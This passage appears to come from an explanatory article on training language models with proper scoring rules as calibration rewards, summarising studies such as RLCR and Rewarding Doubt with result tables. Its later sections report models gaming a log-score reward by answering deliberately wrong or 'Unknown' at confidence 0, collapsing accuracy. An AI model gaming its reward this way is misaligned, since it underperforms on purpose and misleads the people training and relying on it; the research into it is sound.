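|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 0.9 | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 | +0.44 |

Because the log score is proper, a forecast of 0.7 earns the most over many questions about events with a 70% chance of happening, even though the most extreme forecast on the correct side earns the most on any single question.

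The last column shows how the training algorithm can undo this. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, the rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence and training favours 0.9. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found the same effect when they trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was about the same.

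Responses without a readable probability also need a reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the Brier score, describes giving them either −1, the worst possible reward, or −0.25, the reward a forecast of 0.5 always receives.

Reinforcement learning can also train the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of options. The model draws an option, which has probability $p$, according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of $1 - p$ if the option is right and $-p$ if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that the average update is exactly half a gradient step on the Brier score.

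### Five proper scores on the same questions

All strictly proper scores have the same ideal forecast, but they can still produce different models when training is limited. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B separately under five of these scores. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and held out 965 for testing. The model read summaries of news published before a cutoff date, and the questions resolved after that date. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

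Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family, which give extra weight to chosen decision thresholds. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near 0.5. The Brier score here is the squared error for the event alone, which is half of Brier's original score.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
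| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| Untrained | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The event happened in 28.5 percent of the test questions. A forecaster who always gave that probability would have a log score of −0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204, and the untrained model was only moderately better than that. Training with each reward improved all three measures.

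The log reward gave the best log score and ECE, and the Brier reward gave the best Brier score. On each of the other three rewards, the log-trained and Brier-trained models both beat the model trained on that reward. Beta(8,8) may have done worst because it scores low probabilities almost identically, and most of the events were unlikely.

The table is based on one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues also trained the model with three random seeds for each of the two main rewards:

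| Average over three seeds | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.513 | −0.524 |
| Brier score | 0.1651 | 0.1662 |
| ECE | 0.043 | 0.066 |

The log reward kept its advantage on the log score, with all three of its runs beating all three Brier runs. Its runs also had lower ECE on average, though the ranges overlapped slightly. The Brier reward did not keep its small advantage on the Brier score. In a statistical model of the errors, the two sets of forecasts differed consistently. The Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less random variation.

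Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities in this experiment to between 0.001 and 0.999, so no valid forecast could get a log score below about −6.9. The results therefore don't show how training would go if a single confident mistake could be penalised far more heavily. They also come from one base model and one set of training settings, which may suit some rewards better than others.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops forecasting models, and Turtel is its founder and chief executive. The questions came from the company's own software. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which score ranks first.

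### When the model also chooses the answer

The event is fixed in these forecasting questions, but a model that answers an open question chooses both the answer and the confidence, so it can choose an event that is easier to forecast. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score under any of these rules. Propriety doesn't prevent this, because it only concerns how different forecasts of the same event score.

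The obvious remedy is to add a point for a right answer. Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is right. The best confidence to state is still $q$, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. With the log score, the expected reward is then

$$q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q) = q - H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$. With the Brier score, taken as the squared difference between the confidence and 1 or 0, it is

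$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

| Chance of being right | One point plus log score | One point plus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the log score (using natural logs) of the probability it states. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0, while an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right, stated as 30 percent, earns −0.31 on average. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. If the Brier score replaces the log score, the likelier answer always has the higher expected reward.

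Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, derive the general condition. Suppose a right answer earns $\lambda$ points, and $S(p, 1)$ and $S(p, 0)$ are the penalties for stating confidence $p$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The likelier answer always does at least as well if and only if

$$S(p, 1) - S(p, 0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

In other words, a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For the Brier score, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which is never more than 1, so one point for a right answer is enough. For the log score, it is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed number of points is enough. For example, under the log score with one point for a right answer, a right answer at a confidence of 0.01 earns 1 − 4.61 = −3.61, while a wrong one earns −0.01.

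The size of the Brier penalty also matters. Brier's original version is twice as large, and with one point for a correct answer it gives an expected reward of $2q^2 - q$. This is negative for any $q$ between 0 and 0.5, so giving up would again earn more reward on hard questions.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA to make certain questions harder. They compared RLCR with training the same model on a reward for correctness alone.

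| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other data sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The small drop in accuracy on HotpotQA could be due to chance, because the test had only 1,000 questions. The gain in calibration is much larger, but an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar data is still high. The benefit also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

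### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to keep the reward from affecting the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lets the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and trains only the confidence it writes next. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward is the log score of that confidence, clipped at probabilities of 0.001. The reward needs no point for correctness, so Damani and colleagues' condition doesn't apply.

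On TriviaQA, this training cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations did about as well on ECE, at 0.019, but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The training also lowered ECE on medical exam questions, from 0.448 to 0.115, but not on a test of common sense, where it was 0.282 before and 0.293 after.

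Damani and colleagues tried both approaches on a model already trained for correctness, using the Brier score alone as the reward. When they trained the whole response, accuracy fell to zero and the ECE was a perfect 0. When they trained only the analysis and confidence that followed the answer, accuracy was 62.0 percent and the ECE was 0.08. RLCR had a better ECE of 0.03, but its training started from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the answer and confidence together.

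### Do models learn to give up?

The calculation shows that the log score can reward giving up, but not that a model will learn to do so in training. Damani and colleagues first tested whether this happens on an artificial task, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. When the reward was one point plus the log score, the model almost always gave this answer, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score instead of the log score, its accuracy was 34.4 percent and its ECE was 0.02.

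On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5 percent and its ECE 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. However, the test included all the relevant paragraphs, so it could have missed a tendency of the model to give up on harder questions.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find a model giving up when trained on realistic data. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with random paragraphs removed, and separately on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. The table gives the model's accuracy.

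| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Plus 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. On HotpotQA, the relative drop in accuracy was largest on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. When all paragraphs were included, the full log score barely changed accuracy, so the loss of accuracy depends on how often the model is uncertain.

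Multiplying the log score by 0.19 makes the reward safe at confidences above about 0.005, meaning that it never favours a worse answer in that range. Tan and colleagues also construct a reward that is safe at every confidence and keeps a logarithmic penalty for confident mistakes. A right answer with confidence $c$ earns $c$, and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1 - c)$. Training with this reward gave only 33.1 percent accuracy on easy DeepMath problems. A safe reward makes honesty the best strategy, but training may not reach that strategy.

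The Brier reward has its own weakness on very hard questions, where $q^2$ is nearly flat. Improving an answer's chance of being right from 2 to 4 percent raises the expected reward by only 0.0012. This may explain a finding in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Its "Brier score" already included the point for correctness, but optimising it alone made the models explore less on hard questions. The paper therefore added a second reward for accuracy, which raises the expected gain from the same improvement to about 0.021.
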